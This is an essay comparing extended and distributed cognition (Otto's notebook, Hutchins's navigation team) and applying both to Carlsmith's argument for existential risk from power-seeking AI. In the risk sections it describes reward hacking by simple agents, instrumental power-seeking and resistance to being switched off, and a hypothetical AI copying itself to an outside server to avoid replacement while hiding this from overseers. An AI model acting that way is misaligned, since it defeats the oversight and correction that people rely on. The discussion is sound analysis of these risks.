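# Extended and Distributed Cognition: How They Differ and What They Show About AI Risk

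## The two notions and the argument for AI risk in brief

Extended cognition and distributed cognition are two ideas in philosophy and cognitive science about where thinking takes place. Thinking, or cognition, here includes remembering, inferring, deciding and learning. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins keeps this list unchanged from mainstream cognitive science in *Cognition, Distributed* (2001). On the ordinary view, all of this happens in the head. The eyes and ears bring information in, the brain works on it, and the hands carry out the result. A diary or a calculator is just equipment that the thinker uses.

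Extended cognition is the claim that things outside the body are sometimes literally part of one person's thinking. When someone multiplies two long numbers on paper, the written figures are part of the calculation, just as the steps in the brain are. The classic statement of the idea is *The extended mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998). Their examples include multiplication on paper, and their main one is Otto, who has a failing memory and writes down in a notebook what he can't remember.

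Distributed cognition is an approach that studies thinking as a process spread over many parts, typically people, artefacts and procedures, without treating any part as the centre. For example, when people queue at a counter, their positions record the order in which they arrived, so nobody needs to remember the whole order (Hutchins, 2013, *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*).

Either notion can apply to the same AI assistant. Someone might treat it as part of one user's memory, or as part of a bank where staff, software and forms together determine who gets a loan.

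### Helping to think and being part of the thinking

Philosophers distinguish between causation and constitution. A thing contributes causally to a process if it starts the process, speeds it up or keeps it running. It partly constitutes the process if it is one of its parts. Coffee may help a mathematician finish a proof, but it is not part of the reasoning. Extended cognition is a claim about constitution. Its main rival, embedded cognition, accepts that people rely heavily on notebooks and phones but denies that these are part of their thinking.

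In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Adams and Aizawa argue against extended cognition. They open with a joke in which Clark explains that a pencil thought two and two make four because it was coupled to a mathematician. They argue that a tight link between a person and a notebook does not by itself make the notebook part of the person's memory, and they call the mistaken inference the coupling-constitution fallacy. A motor nerve, for example, is coupled to the muscle it drives, and the chemical it releases makes the muscle contract, but the nerve is not part of the muscle and the release is not part of the contraction. Adams and Aizawa hold that recognisably cognitive processes take place in the brain and do not cross its boundary. They present this view as orthodox science that evidence could overturn.

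The nerve example shows that coupling is not enough to make something a part. Coupled things can still be parts, as when neurons in the brain act on one another causally and all belong to the same piece of thinking. A later reply, *Dissolving the Causal-Constitution Fallacy*, defends the idea that constitution can itself unfold over time, through the continuing interaction between small components and the larger system. If so, a history of causal exchange might be what makes something a part. Philosophers still dispute this, but the distinction between being coupled to something and being part of it still helps us check dramatic wording. If an accountant can no longer spot an error once the AI assistant is off, the accountant has lost a skill, whether the assistant was part of the accountant's mind or only a help to it.

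Choosing the unit of analysis is a separate decision. The unit is the thing whose thinking someone wants to explain, such as a person, a person with a tool, or a whole crew. *Cognition, Distributed* points out that writing things down does not enlarge anyone's memory, but lets people do the job with different skills, namely writing and reading. If the unit is a shopper alone, a written list leaves memory no better than before, but if the unit includes the list, recall is close to perfect and fails in new ways, such as when the shopper leaves the list at home. Hutchins passes on a rule from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson that the unit should be large enough that nothing important about the behaviour stays inexplicable, which usually puts its boundaries where little information crosses.

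Studying a larger unit than the individual does not commit anyone to the claim that anything outside the brain is part of the thinking. An accident investigator can treat two pilots and their instruments as one system and still hold that all the thinking happens in the pilots' heads. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh go further in *Distributed Cognition*. They hold that a process is not cognitive merely because it happens in a brain, and that a cockpit or a ship's bridge can be the cognitive system under study.

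### What makes a risk existential

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This definition follows the philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, who sorts the possible outcomes into four classes. Humanity may die out early, survive without ever coming near the highest level of technology it could reach, reach that level in a dismal and irreparable form, or reach it in good order and later ruin its prospects. All four outcomes are irreversible. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between these two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only total extinction would end a history that might have continued for a billion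 years.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that writers on both sides of the AI debate use the term more loosely than this, treating "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" as interchangeable. They proposed understanding existential risk primarily as the risk of extinction. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes too soon. The broad definition suits AI better, because some of the worst outcomes would leave people alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list permanent disempowerment alongside extinction and irreversible collapse. A disempowered humanity would lose its influence over the long-run course of civilisation and any realistic means of regaining it,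 though people might still live in material comfort.

### Carlsmith's argument

The standard argument for an existential risk from AI is about power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) starts from systems with three properties. Advanced capability means the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people.

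A system can have one of these properties without the others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't show that a language model is an agentic planner, since the model may have no objective that the plan serves.

From there the argument runs in six steps, each conditional on the ones before it, with 2070 as the horizon:

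1. It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with all three properties.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, and some of the faulty ones look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with very large effects (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage between them).
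5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

The middle steps depend on misalignment, which is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. Developers often train systems by rewarding what they can measure, which is seldom exactly what they want. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts the argument as a whole but gives good examples of the problem. One agent was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests.

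On this argument, a misplaced goal becomes dangerous because power is useful for almost any goal. A system told to raise a factory's output will do better with more money and computing power, and worse if someone switches it off, so it can have reason to seek power without any wish to dominate people. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and it is why Carlsmith sets AI apart from other hazardous technology. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not actively resist the cleanup. In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5 per cent, a subjective and unstable estimate, and a year later raised it to more than 10 per cent.

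Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that much follows from this. Money would help with most of what Thorstad wants too, but that is no reason to expect someone who also cares about other people and the rule of law to rob a bank, even with no chance of arrest. The argument needs AI systems that would pursue power as far as permanently disempowering humanity, and simple agents with buckets and keys are poor evidence for that. This is a real gap in the argument, but Thorstad's evidence on the other side is thin. It includes a conversation in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was given the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and still refused to give everyone tumours for research. An ethical answer in conversation is weak evidence of what a system will do during a long task with access to money and tools. Carlsmith's argument therefore holds up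 as an account of how things could go wrong, but how likely that is remains a matter of judgement.

When Carlsmith wrote, existing systems seemed to lack agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and write most of the code at the leading laboratories. Methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect.

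AI could also lead to catastrophe in ways other than misaligned power-seeking. People may deliberately use it to do enormous harm, for example by designing a pathogen. Humanity may also gradually hand over its decisions to AI until it has no real influence left, even if no single disaster occurs.

### An agent apart from its users

In the power-seeking argument, the AI is a bounded agent, separate from the people who use it, that has its own objectives and takes power from humans. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a short version, in which AIs with long-term goals may be inclined to seek power and disempower humanity.

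Carlsmith is more careful, allowing that a system with advanced capability may consist of many smaller interacting systems, and that an agentic planner may consist of parts that do not plan. Carlsmith also counts corporations and nations as human agents, and notes that the most powerful human actors have always been groups equipped with technology. So the argument does not depend on the AI being a single machine, but it does require that AI systems be distinct from people and that the troublesome objectives belong to the AI systems.

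Both notions challenge that line. If an AI system can be part of a user's own thinking, it may shape what the user believes and wants without ever acting as the user's rival. And if a thinking process can be spread across staff, software and procedures, together they may produce a harmful course of action that no person or AI system among them planned.

### Three tests for a useful frame

Few authors connect either notion directly to existential risk. Clark and Chalmers asked where one person's mind stops, Hutchins asked how groups and cultures get cognitive work done, and Carlsmith wrote about power-seeking machines. Parts of the assessment below therefore apply their ideas to a question they did not address.

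Hutchins holds that distributed cognition is a perspective that makes no empirical claims, and that no experiment could prove or disprove it. Any process will look distributed at some scale, so the perspective is worth using only if it helps us discover something. Extended cognition does make a claim about where a mind ends that could be false, but even if it is true, it might make no difference to anyone's safety. Three questions help separate the useful applications from the rest.

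In ordinary terms, the accountant relied too much on a tool. Calling the tool part of the accountant's mind adds nothing unless it reveals a failure that this description misses. One possible example is a software update that changes overnight what the accountant in effect remembers.

A frame changes only the vocabulary unless it leads to a different test, rule or design. For example, a developer can test a model on its own before release, but if people and models together fail in ways that none of them does alone, someone has to test the group, which is a different and more expensive experiment.

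Both notions can lead people to overlook known dangers of AI. Suppose an AI system copies itself to an outside server to avoid replacement. An investigator who looks only at how the whole organisation works may trace every meeting and approval that led up to the event, but miss that the AI planned it and hid it from the rest of the organisation. Treating the AI as part of its user's mind carries a similar danger, because people do not search their own memories for someone else's intentions.

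## Extended cognition: when a tool counts as part of a person's mind

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which shapes fall down the screen and the player turns them to fit the gaps below. They imagine three people judging whether a shape will fit. The first turns it mentally, the second can press a button that turns it on the screen, and the third, in some future, has a brain implant that turns it as fast as the button does. Most of us would say that the implant's work is part of the third person's thinking. The button does the same work, and the only clear difference is that it is outside the skull. That difference can't settle whether the button's work is also part of thinking, because the dispute is about whether being outside the skull matters.

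The example draws on research into real players by the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio. They calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000. Players used the button both to position a shape and to find out whether it would fit. Kirsh and Maglio call this second use an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a mental task easier. In contrast, filling a hole in a dam with cement is a pragmatic action, because the builder simply wants the hole filled.

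Clark and Chalmers draw the parity principle from such cases: if a part of the world works in a way that we would unhesitatingly call part of a cognitive process if it happened in the head, then it is part of that process. The principle does not imply that buttons work like neurons. *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition* (Kaplan, 2012) reports that Clark later treated the principle only as a way to loosen the assumption that minds stop at the skin.

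One objection is that a player can walk away from the button, whereas people take their brains everywhere. Clark and Chalmers agree that this portable equipment is worth studying in its own right. But they think the objection shows that a tool must be reliably available, and some tools are, like the slide rule that an engineer always wears on a belt. Brains are not perfectly reliable either, since people lose some abilities when they are asleep or drunk.

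### Otto's notebook

Someone could accept all this about turning shapes and still hold that beliefs are entirely in the head. Clark and Chalmers's main example is therefore about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, thinks for a moment, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, and goes there too. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

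1. Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before she recalls it.
2. She counts as believing it because the information is there when she needs it and guides what she does. Its being in her head is not what makes it a belief.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook is there when he needs it and guides what he does in the same way.
4. So Otto believes that the museum is on 53rd Street even before he opens the notebook.
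5. The entry is part of what his having that belief consists in, and it is outside his body.
6. So some beliefs are partly outside the body.

The third premise, that the entry does for Otto what memory does for Inga, is the most open to dispute. Hardly anyone would deny that Inga has the belief, and the second premise is a form of functionalism, the widely held view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does, whatever it is made of. But the entry and the memory do the same thing only if that thing is described loosely, for example as "holds an address and supplies it when needed". They differ a good deal in the details, because Otto has to take out the notebook, find the page and read it.

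Clark and Chalmers call these differences shallow. If Inga's friend Lucy had an unusually slow link between her memory and the rest of her brain, she would still have beliefs. The robot in the film *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed in front of it, but they are still memories. An opponent can still say that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns the address by reading it. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what Otto does, just as it would be needless to say that Inga believes her memory contains the address.

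They also describe a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. In their view, the twins have different beliefs although nothing in their heads differs. The example illustrates this conclusion vividly but gives an opponent no new reason to accept it, because the twins would also walk to different streets if both believed that the museum is at the address written in their notebook.

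Philosophers disagree about how much the thesis claims. In *Breaking the Waves*, Wheeler defines it as the claim that brain, body and world together make up the machinery of thought in some actual cases. In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, a reply to critics, Clark describes the original claim more cautiously, as saying that minds would extend in circumstances that are fairly easy to imagine and need no great leap in technology. This leaves open how often it happens.

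### What the trust-and-glue conditions rule out

Not every notebook is like Otto's. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of his case, and each excludes something.

One condition is that the tool is reliably at hand. Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it would be relevant. This condition excludes a guidebook that a tourist opens once and a personal organiser whose owner often says "I don't know" without looking. It may be too strict as a general test for belief. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, points out that people often fail to use relevant information in their own memories, and we do not conclude that they never believed it.

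Otto can *easily consult* the information. If he struggled to retrieve it and sometimes failed, or needed a psychotherapist's help, we would hesitate to say that he believed it, just as we would with a memory in his head.

The information must be *automatically endorsed*, as when Otto accepts what he reads in his notebook without checking it. This criterion excludes most of what other people tell us, because we weigh it before accepting it. But Clark and Chalmers allow that one partner in an unusually interdependent couple could hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about favourite meals.

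The person must have *endorsed the information in the past*. The address is in Otto's notebook because he once accepted it and wrote it down. This requirement excludes a page that nobody has read. Clark and Chalmers are unsure about it, because people may pick up ordinary beliefs without consciously accepting them, for example through subliminal perception. Clark leaves the requirement out of his later lists.

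The conditions can also be met to different degrees, and in borderline cases there may be no fact about whether the person has the belief. Clark and Chalmers decline to say what Otto believes if someone tampers with his notebook.

### Tools that differ from the brain

If we judge by parity, we look for tools that do what brains already do. The philosophers John Sutton and Richard Menary have developed a later version of extended cognition, based on the observation that tools are often useful because they work differently from the brain and complement it. Figures written on paper stay put while a mathematician attends to something else, unlike figures held in mind. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) gives the example of actors who used props, diagrams of the plot and bodily positions to support their memories, and could switch between a remarkable number of roles. The paper treats this integration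 as a spectrum, with no sharp line between using a tool and thinking with it.

Clark and Chalmers already hint at this when they describe language as a complement to our inner states and suggest that children's brains develop to fit the tools around them. The change of emphasis protects the thesis from one objection, since showing that a notebook works differently from memory no longer counts against it. But it also means giving up the simple argument from Otto. If the notebook need not do what a memory does, defenders of the thesis need another reason to count it as part of Otto's remembering and not just a help. Pointing out that tools and brains complement each other is not enough, because a defender of embedded cognition can agree with that.

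Clark, in *Supersizing the mind*, holds that the organism, and especially its brain, remains the core and the most active part of the extended system. It is Otto who finds the notebook, keeps it up to date and decides when to open it. On this organism-centred view, thinking can spread beyond the body but is still organised around it. Hutchins objects to assuming any such centre.

### The charge of confusing coupling with constitution

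Clark answers Adams and Aizawa's joke about the thinking pencil with a parody in which a neuron in a monkey's visual cortex thinks there is a spiral pattern because it is coupled to the monkey. The idea of a thinking neuron is just as absurd, yet the neuron is certainly part of what enables the monkey to see the spiral, so a part of a thinking system does not itself have to think. Clark adds that nobody claimed that just any coupling would be enough, and that most of the original paper spelled out the right kind.

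This deals with the joke, but it is still reasonable to ask why that kind of coupling should make something part of a person's mind. Adams and Aizawa think the answer depends on the nature of the thing itself. They propose that a cognitive process must involve non-derived content, which is meaning that does not depend on a social convention. The word "dog" means dog because English speakers use it that way. A brain state that represents a dog does not get its meaning from an agreement, and people could not make one, since nobody can pick out the brain state to assign it a meaning. Otto's notebook contains only words, so on this proposal storing an address in it is not a cognitive process.

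Clark replies by imagining Martians who store pictures of printed text in their heads and read them later. The stored text gets its meaning from convention, as Otto's handwriting does, but we would surely count it as part of the Martians' memory. Clark also argues that even if thinking must involve some non-derived content, it does not follow that every part must have it, just as conscious beings have many parts that are not conscious. When Otto reads the notebook, his brain supplies plenty of non-derived content.

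Clark has the stronger argument here. Kaplan points out that philosophers don't agree on what non-derived content is or how a physical system comes to have it, and that Adams and Aizawa themselves concede it is unclear which objects have it. That makes it a poor test of what counts as part of a mind.

Adams and Aizawa's second argument doesn't depend on a theory of meaning. They say that brains process information according to their own principles, but that tools as varied as a piece of string, a rock and a DVD player share no information-processing principles. A single science is therefore unlikely to cover brains together with their tools. They argue this only in general terms, and Rupert supplies the experimental detail.

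### Rupert's case for embedded cognition

Rupert gives an everyday example of how heavily thinking can depend on a person's surroundings. If a friend is the only other living thing in a room, someone looking for them can glance around for movement and does not need a detailed mental picture of everything there. Psychologists who accept this will study how people exploit their surroundings, and will assume less elaborate machinery in the head. But the fact that thinking depends on something does not make that thing part of the mind. Similarly, nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

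So Rupert looks for a finding that extended cognition explains better than embedded cognition does. Clark and Chalmers use memory as their example, so it should be the best case for extended cognition, but people's memories have features that notebooks lack.

In one kind of experiment, people learn a list of pairs, such as the names of husbands and wives. The experimenter then says that all the couples have divorced and remarried, and asks people to learn the new pairs. They learn these more slowly than the first list because the old pairs interfere, an effect psychologists call negative transfer. If someone writes both lists down instead, there is no reason to expect the first to interfere with the second, since the person can copy out the new pairs and read off the right answer at the first attempt.

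In another experiment, Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower asked people to remember pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball". Some read a ready-made sentence, "The cow chased the ball", and others made up their own. The second group remembered the pairs much better, which psychologists call the generation effect. It should make no difference who wrote the sentence if people can look it up in a notebook. The generation effect shows human memory working well, whereas interference could be seen as a malfunction. If interference were the only example, a defender of extended cognition might say that brains and notebooks differ only when something goes wrong.

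Rupert did not run the notebook versions of these experiments, but there is little doubt how they would turn out. Rupert concludes that remembering and looking things up are different kinds of process, and that little is gained by grouping them. A category broad enough to include both would mean only "having some access to the information". In that sense, a person who lived in a library would remember everything in its books. To explain which questions that person could answer, we would still have to distinguish what was in the person's head from what was on the shelves.

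Kaplan reports that Clark and Wheeler reply that parity never required such detailed similarity. They argue that a notebook and a memory only have to match at a more abstract level, where both store information and make it available for action. Clark's Martian example also supports this reply, since a stored picture of a page would presumably show no generation effect but would still be memory. Rupert could answer that human memory systems, though varied, share patterns of learning and forgetting that notebooks lack.

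Kaplan concludes that neither side gives an independent reason for preferring its own level of detail. That seems right, and the best level probably depends on what we want to explain. We can explain why Otto walked to 53rd Street by saying that he had the address, but we need the finer description to explain why people mix up two lists. Rupert also argues that if embedded cognition explains everything that extended cognition explains, we should prefer it because it requires less revision of what we already think. It also fits ordinary speech, in which nobody says "Yesterday I saw my memory of last week's trip to the beach". Ordinary speech is not much of a problem for Clark and Chalmers, since they recommend a wider use of "belief" that they expect to explain more. Rupert's evidence suggests that, for memory at least, this wider use explains less than they hoped.

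### Would the mind include the internet?

If a notebook can be part of someone's mind, it is hard to say which other tools don't count. Philosophers call this worry cognitive bloat. *From Representation to Enactment* (2025) illustrates it with a translator who works with a source text, a keyboard, a dictionary, a terminology database and various websites. All of them affect the translation, but counting them all as parts of the translator's mind would be absurd.

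In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of their conditions for counting as part of a person's mind, unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Few people fit that description then, but a great many do now that so many carry a phone everywhere, so this reason for excluding the internet is much weaker.

Rupert had made the same point with the telephone. Directory enquiries was always available and easy to ring, and callers accepted whatever number the operator gave. So if being at hand, easily consulted and automatically endorsed is enough, Otto had true beliefs about the telephone number of everyone in the directory. The requirement of past endorsement prevents this, because Otto never accepted those numbers one by one. (It would also exclude most of what a language model says, since the model composes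 its answers afresh.)

But Rupert thinks that relying on past endorsement creates a problem for extended cognition. Conscious endorsement happens inside the person. If it determines which outside information counts as a belief, then the inside of the person has a special status, and it becomes natural to say that the person is using the notebook as a tool. On Clark's organism-centred view, the inside does have a special status, but the mind can still extend beyond it. This is consistent, because a system can have a centre and still have parts elsewhere. But it makes extended cognition less radical and only slightly different from embedded cognition.

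### The mutual manipulability test

Kaplan tries to get past the stalemate by asking how scientists decide what belongs to any mechanism, cognitive or not. Kaplan borrows a test called mutual manipulability from the philosopher Carl Craver. It consists of two experiments. In the bottom-up experiment, the researcher changes the state of the suspected part and sees whether the performance of the whole system changes. In the top-down experiment, the researcher changes the system's performance by setting it to work and sees whether the state of the part changes. The part belongs to the mechanism if both experiments produce these changes and neither intervention affects the result by some other route. If taking away Otto's notebook also terrified him, for example, the fear might explain a drop in his performance, so the experiment would not show that the notebook was part of the mechanism.

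Neuroscientists already work like this. One team found neurons in the monkey brain that fire in time with a vibration on the skin, so giving the monkey the task changed the neurons' activity. Another team later had monkeys compare the frequencies of two vibrations, and replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of those neurons. The monkeys did just as well, so stimulating the neurons directly was enough to guide their judgement. Gravity fails the test because doubling or halving it alters how people reach for things, but reaching does not alter gravity.

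Kaplan takes the bottom-up half of the test for Otto's notebook from Clark. If someone deletes the entry, Otto does not go to 53rd Street, and if someone changes it to 56th Street, he goes there instead. The top-down half is to give Otto something to remember and see whether the notebook's contents change. Kaplan expects Otto to add and rewrite entries, so the notebook passes provisionally, since nobody has done the experiment.

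Otto's notebook does not clearly pass the top-down half of the test. When Otto writes something down, the task changes the notebook. But when he only looks up an address, as in the original example, the only change is which page is open. A printed street map, which Otto would never write on, seems to fail altogether. Kaplan says that the test gives only a sufficient condition, so failing it does not prove that something is not a part. But Kaplan then uses failure to exclude gravity, which is valid only if passing the test is also a necessary condition.

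Krickel, in *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion*, raises two further problems. Being tired makes people sleep and sleeping makes them less tired, so each can be used to change the other, but neither is part of the other. Krickel therefore restores a requirement from Craver's version that Kaplan had dropped, that the suspected part must fall within the place and time of the whole activity. The second problem is that the test still lets in too much. In one experiment that Kaplan discusses, people copying a pattern of coloured blocks kept glancing back at it instead of memorising it, and took about three times as long when they had to keep their gaze fixed. Kaplan concludes that the eye movements are part of the remembering. By the same reasoning, so are the arm movements, because preventing them disrupts the copying and a new pattern changes them, but nobody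 on either side thinks that this makes arms part of memory.

Krickel's solution is to vary the task. A part belongs to a mental ability only if it is involved however the experimenter tests that ability. People could say aloud where each block should go without using their arms, so their arms fail the test. Gestures are a more promising candidate. People gesture on the telephone and in the dark, they gesture more when a problem is harder, and they solve fewer problems when they are not allowed to gesture. To pass this stricter test, Otto's notebook would have to be involved whether someone asked him for the address in person, by telephone or in writing. That is plausible for Otto, and Krickel allows different results for different kinds of people, such as patients and healthy subjects. The notebook would fail the test for someone who sometimes looks in it and sometimes just remembers.

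Several recent papers apply this kind of test to AI. *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems*, a short proposal without results, does so most directly. In its bottom-up experiment, researchers change a language model's memory, context or training and see whether the user reasons differently. In the top-down experiment, they change the user's goals or prompts and see whether the model's outputs change. The paper also proposes a score for how closely the person and model are integrated, on eight dimensions. Both experiments would succeed with almost any chatbot conversation, and also with two people talking on the telephone. The top-down experiment should change the performance of the person and model as a whole. Changing the user's prompt shows only that the user affects the model, and two things can affect each other without either being part of the other, as tiredness and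 sleep do. Whether the model counts as part of the user's mind would therefore depend almost entirely on the integration score.

*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes three criteria for AI systems that run in the background of daily life, such as those managing a person's schedule and messages. The system and the user must adapt to each other, the system must do the same job as the mental function it takes over, and each must causally affect the other. The paper derives five testable predictions and challenges anyone who rejects its conclusion either to give up functionalism or to name something measurable that is still missing. Rupert's experiments are one answer to that challenge, because a calendar assistant can do the same job as a person's memory for appointments without showing interference between old and new appointments.

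*From Representation to Enactment* considers a more mathematical way to draw the boundary, the Markov blanket, which is the set of variables through which a system and its surroundings influence each other. It finds that a Markov blanket describes a system's boundary only once someone has specified the system, so it cannot by itself show whether the translator's database is inside. To decide that, the paper uses other criteria, including whether the translator regularly hands part of the work to the tool and depends on the result. These criteria are similar to the trust-and-glue conditions.

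### Does anything practical depend on it?

Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Suppose a thief takes Otto's notebook. The thief has damaged Otto's memory if the notebook is part of his mind, or taken a tool he needs to find his way around the city if it is not. Otto suffers the same loss either way, and most people would judge the theft by that loss.

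Two papers from 2026 suggest that important questions about AI can be answered without deciding where the mind stops. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that anyone who disrupts a system that people are actively reasoning with owes them a justification in proportion to what they lose, even if the system only supports their thinking and isn't part of it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) holds that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended", because a careful user does not accept its answers automatically. It concludes that the important questions are how working with the model affects people's unaided abilities, and what the person and the model achieve together.

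Whether the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind could matter more where a rule protects people regardless of how much they lose. Suppose Otto keeps an exact copy at home, so he loses only ten minutes when the notebook is stolen. Someone who thinks the notebook is part of his mind may still see a violation of his person, while someone who thinks it is a tool will see a petty theft. Or suppose the police want to read the notebook. Many legal systems let police read a suspect's diary with a warrant but do not let them force the suspect to say what he remembers, so extended cognition would give Otto's lawyer a new argument against letting them read it. That argument would not decide the case, since courts allow the police to take blood samples even though a suspect's blood is certainly part of the suspect. A legislature could also protect the notebooks of people with dementia simply because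 their owners depend on them so heavily.

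## Distributed cognition: how a task is carried out across people and instruments

Whereas Otto looks up an address alone, finding the position of a large ship close to shore can take up to ten people. Hutchins's study of how they do it became the best-known case of distributed cognition. In 1984 Hutchins was a civilian scientist at a US Navy laboratory and an experienced yacht navigator. *Cognition in the Wild* (Hutchins, 1995) describes how he went aboard a Navy ship to study how individuals think at work, and realised only after a first period at sea how much of the thinking they divided among themselves. The book calls the ship the *Palau*, a pseudonym, and treats its whole navigation team as one system that computes.

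### From landmark to chart

Navigators near land find their ship's position from landmarks whose positions they know. If a lighthouse lies due east of the ship, the ship must be somewhere on a line running due west from the lighthouse. The direction, or bearing, of a second landmark gives another line, and the ship is where the two lines cross. Navigators take a third bearing as a check, because two lines nearly always cross somewhere, even if one is wrong. Three lines usually form a triangle instead of meeting at a point. A small triangle suggests that the position is accurate, and a large one suggests that someone has made a mistake.

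One person can do all this, given enough time. In confined waters the Navy wants a new fix about every three minutes, so it divides the job. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, go through the cycle person by person, and Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, gives a slightly simpler version. Together they yield this sequence:

| Who | Instrument | What they do | Form of the information |
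|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing timer-recorder | Telephone circuit | Calls the moment for taking bearings | A spoken signal |
| Two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship | Alidade, a telescopic sight with a scale driven by the gyrocompass | Line up a hairline with each landmark and read the scale | An alignment, then a number of degrees |
| The same bearing takers | Telephone circuit | Report the number | Spoken digits |
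| Bearing timer-recorder | Bearing log | Writes the number down and repeats it aloud | Written digits, then spoken ones |
| Plotter | Hoey, a protractor with one movable arm | Sets the arm to the number | An angle |
| Plotter | Chart | Draws the three lines and finds where they meet | Pencil lines, then a position |

Suppose a water tower has a bearing of 57 degrees. That bearing is first an alignment in the alidade, then a number on its scale, words spoken over the telephone, a written entry in the log, the angle of a metal arm and finally a line on the chart. Each of these is a representational state, a piece of information in a particular medium. Hutchins describes the computation as the movement of representational states from one medium to the next. Each step is trivial for the person who does it, and the steps produce a position only because they happen in the right order.

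The sailors also have to take the bearings at the right time. A ship doing ten knots moves about five metres a second, so two bearings taken ten seconds apart come from positions about 50 metres apart. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water, others read the radar, and the navigator and an assistant compare the results and give orders to the helmsman.

Only the team and its instruments together carry out this computation, which turns a view of the coast into a position. The bearing takers can find a landmark and read a scale without knowing where the ship is. The recorder can write down numbers without seeing the landmarks, and the plotter can draw the lines without seeing the shore. But the plotter knows the ship's position as soon as the lines cross, and critics of the idea that the ship thinks rely heavily on this point.

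The way the Navy assigns jobs affects how well the team copes with mistakes. In a report he co-wrote, Hutchins points out that novices start with the simplest jobs, gathering the readings, and then move through the team's jobs in the same order as the information does. The plotter has therefore usually done the bearing taker's job and knows how it goes wrong. AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier chapter by Hutchins, similarly states the main argument that overlapping knowledge lets the team keep going when one member fails.

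Hutchins compares navigation on the *Palau* with that of traditional navigators in Micronesia, who cross open ocean without charts. They follow the apparent movement of a neighbouring island against the stars, and where no island is in sight they imagine one beyond the horizon. Hutchins argues that both methods solve the same problem under the same constraints, but represent it differently. Most of the difference between the two groups is in the charts, instruments and procedures that the Navy's sailors inherited. Someone who credited the Navy's results to its sailors' brains might wrongly conclude that the sailors have more advanced minds than the Micronesians.

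### When the gyrocompass failed

On one passage into San Diego harbour the *Palau* lost steam power and then its gyrocompass. The alidades could now show only where a landmark was relative to the ship's bow. To get a bearing that the plotter could use, the team had to add four numbers:

true bearing = C + D + V + RB

C is the ship's heading by magnetic compass. D is deviation, the error the ship's metal causes in that compass. V is variation, the local difference between magnetic north and true north. RB is the relative bearing, the angle between the bow and the landmark. If the compass reads 40 degrees, deviation is 2, variation is 14 and the landmark is 30 degrees to the right of the bow, the true bearing is 86.

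The plotter and the recorder had no procedure for sharing the work of this sum. They began each of the first 15 calculations with whatever number one of them already had in mind or had just heard from the other. After the 12th, the plotter could no longer keep up with the mental arithmetic and fetched a calculator. At the 16th, the plotter handed it to the recorder and told the recorder what to add. The two left deviation out of the first 24 calculations, until they noticed that this was causing large errors.

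After 30-odd calculations, the team settled into adding C, D and V only once per fix, since they are the same for all three landmarks, and then adding each relative bearing to that sum. This takes five additions instead of the nine needed to work out the three bearings separately. During the 42nd calculation, they began to call the intermediate sum the "total".

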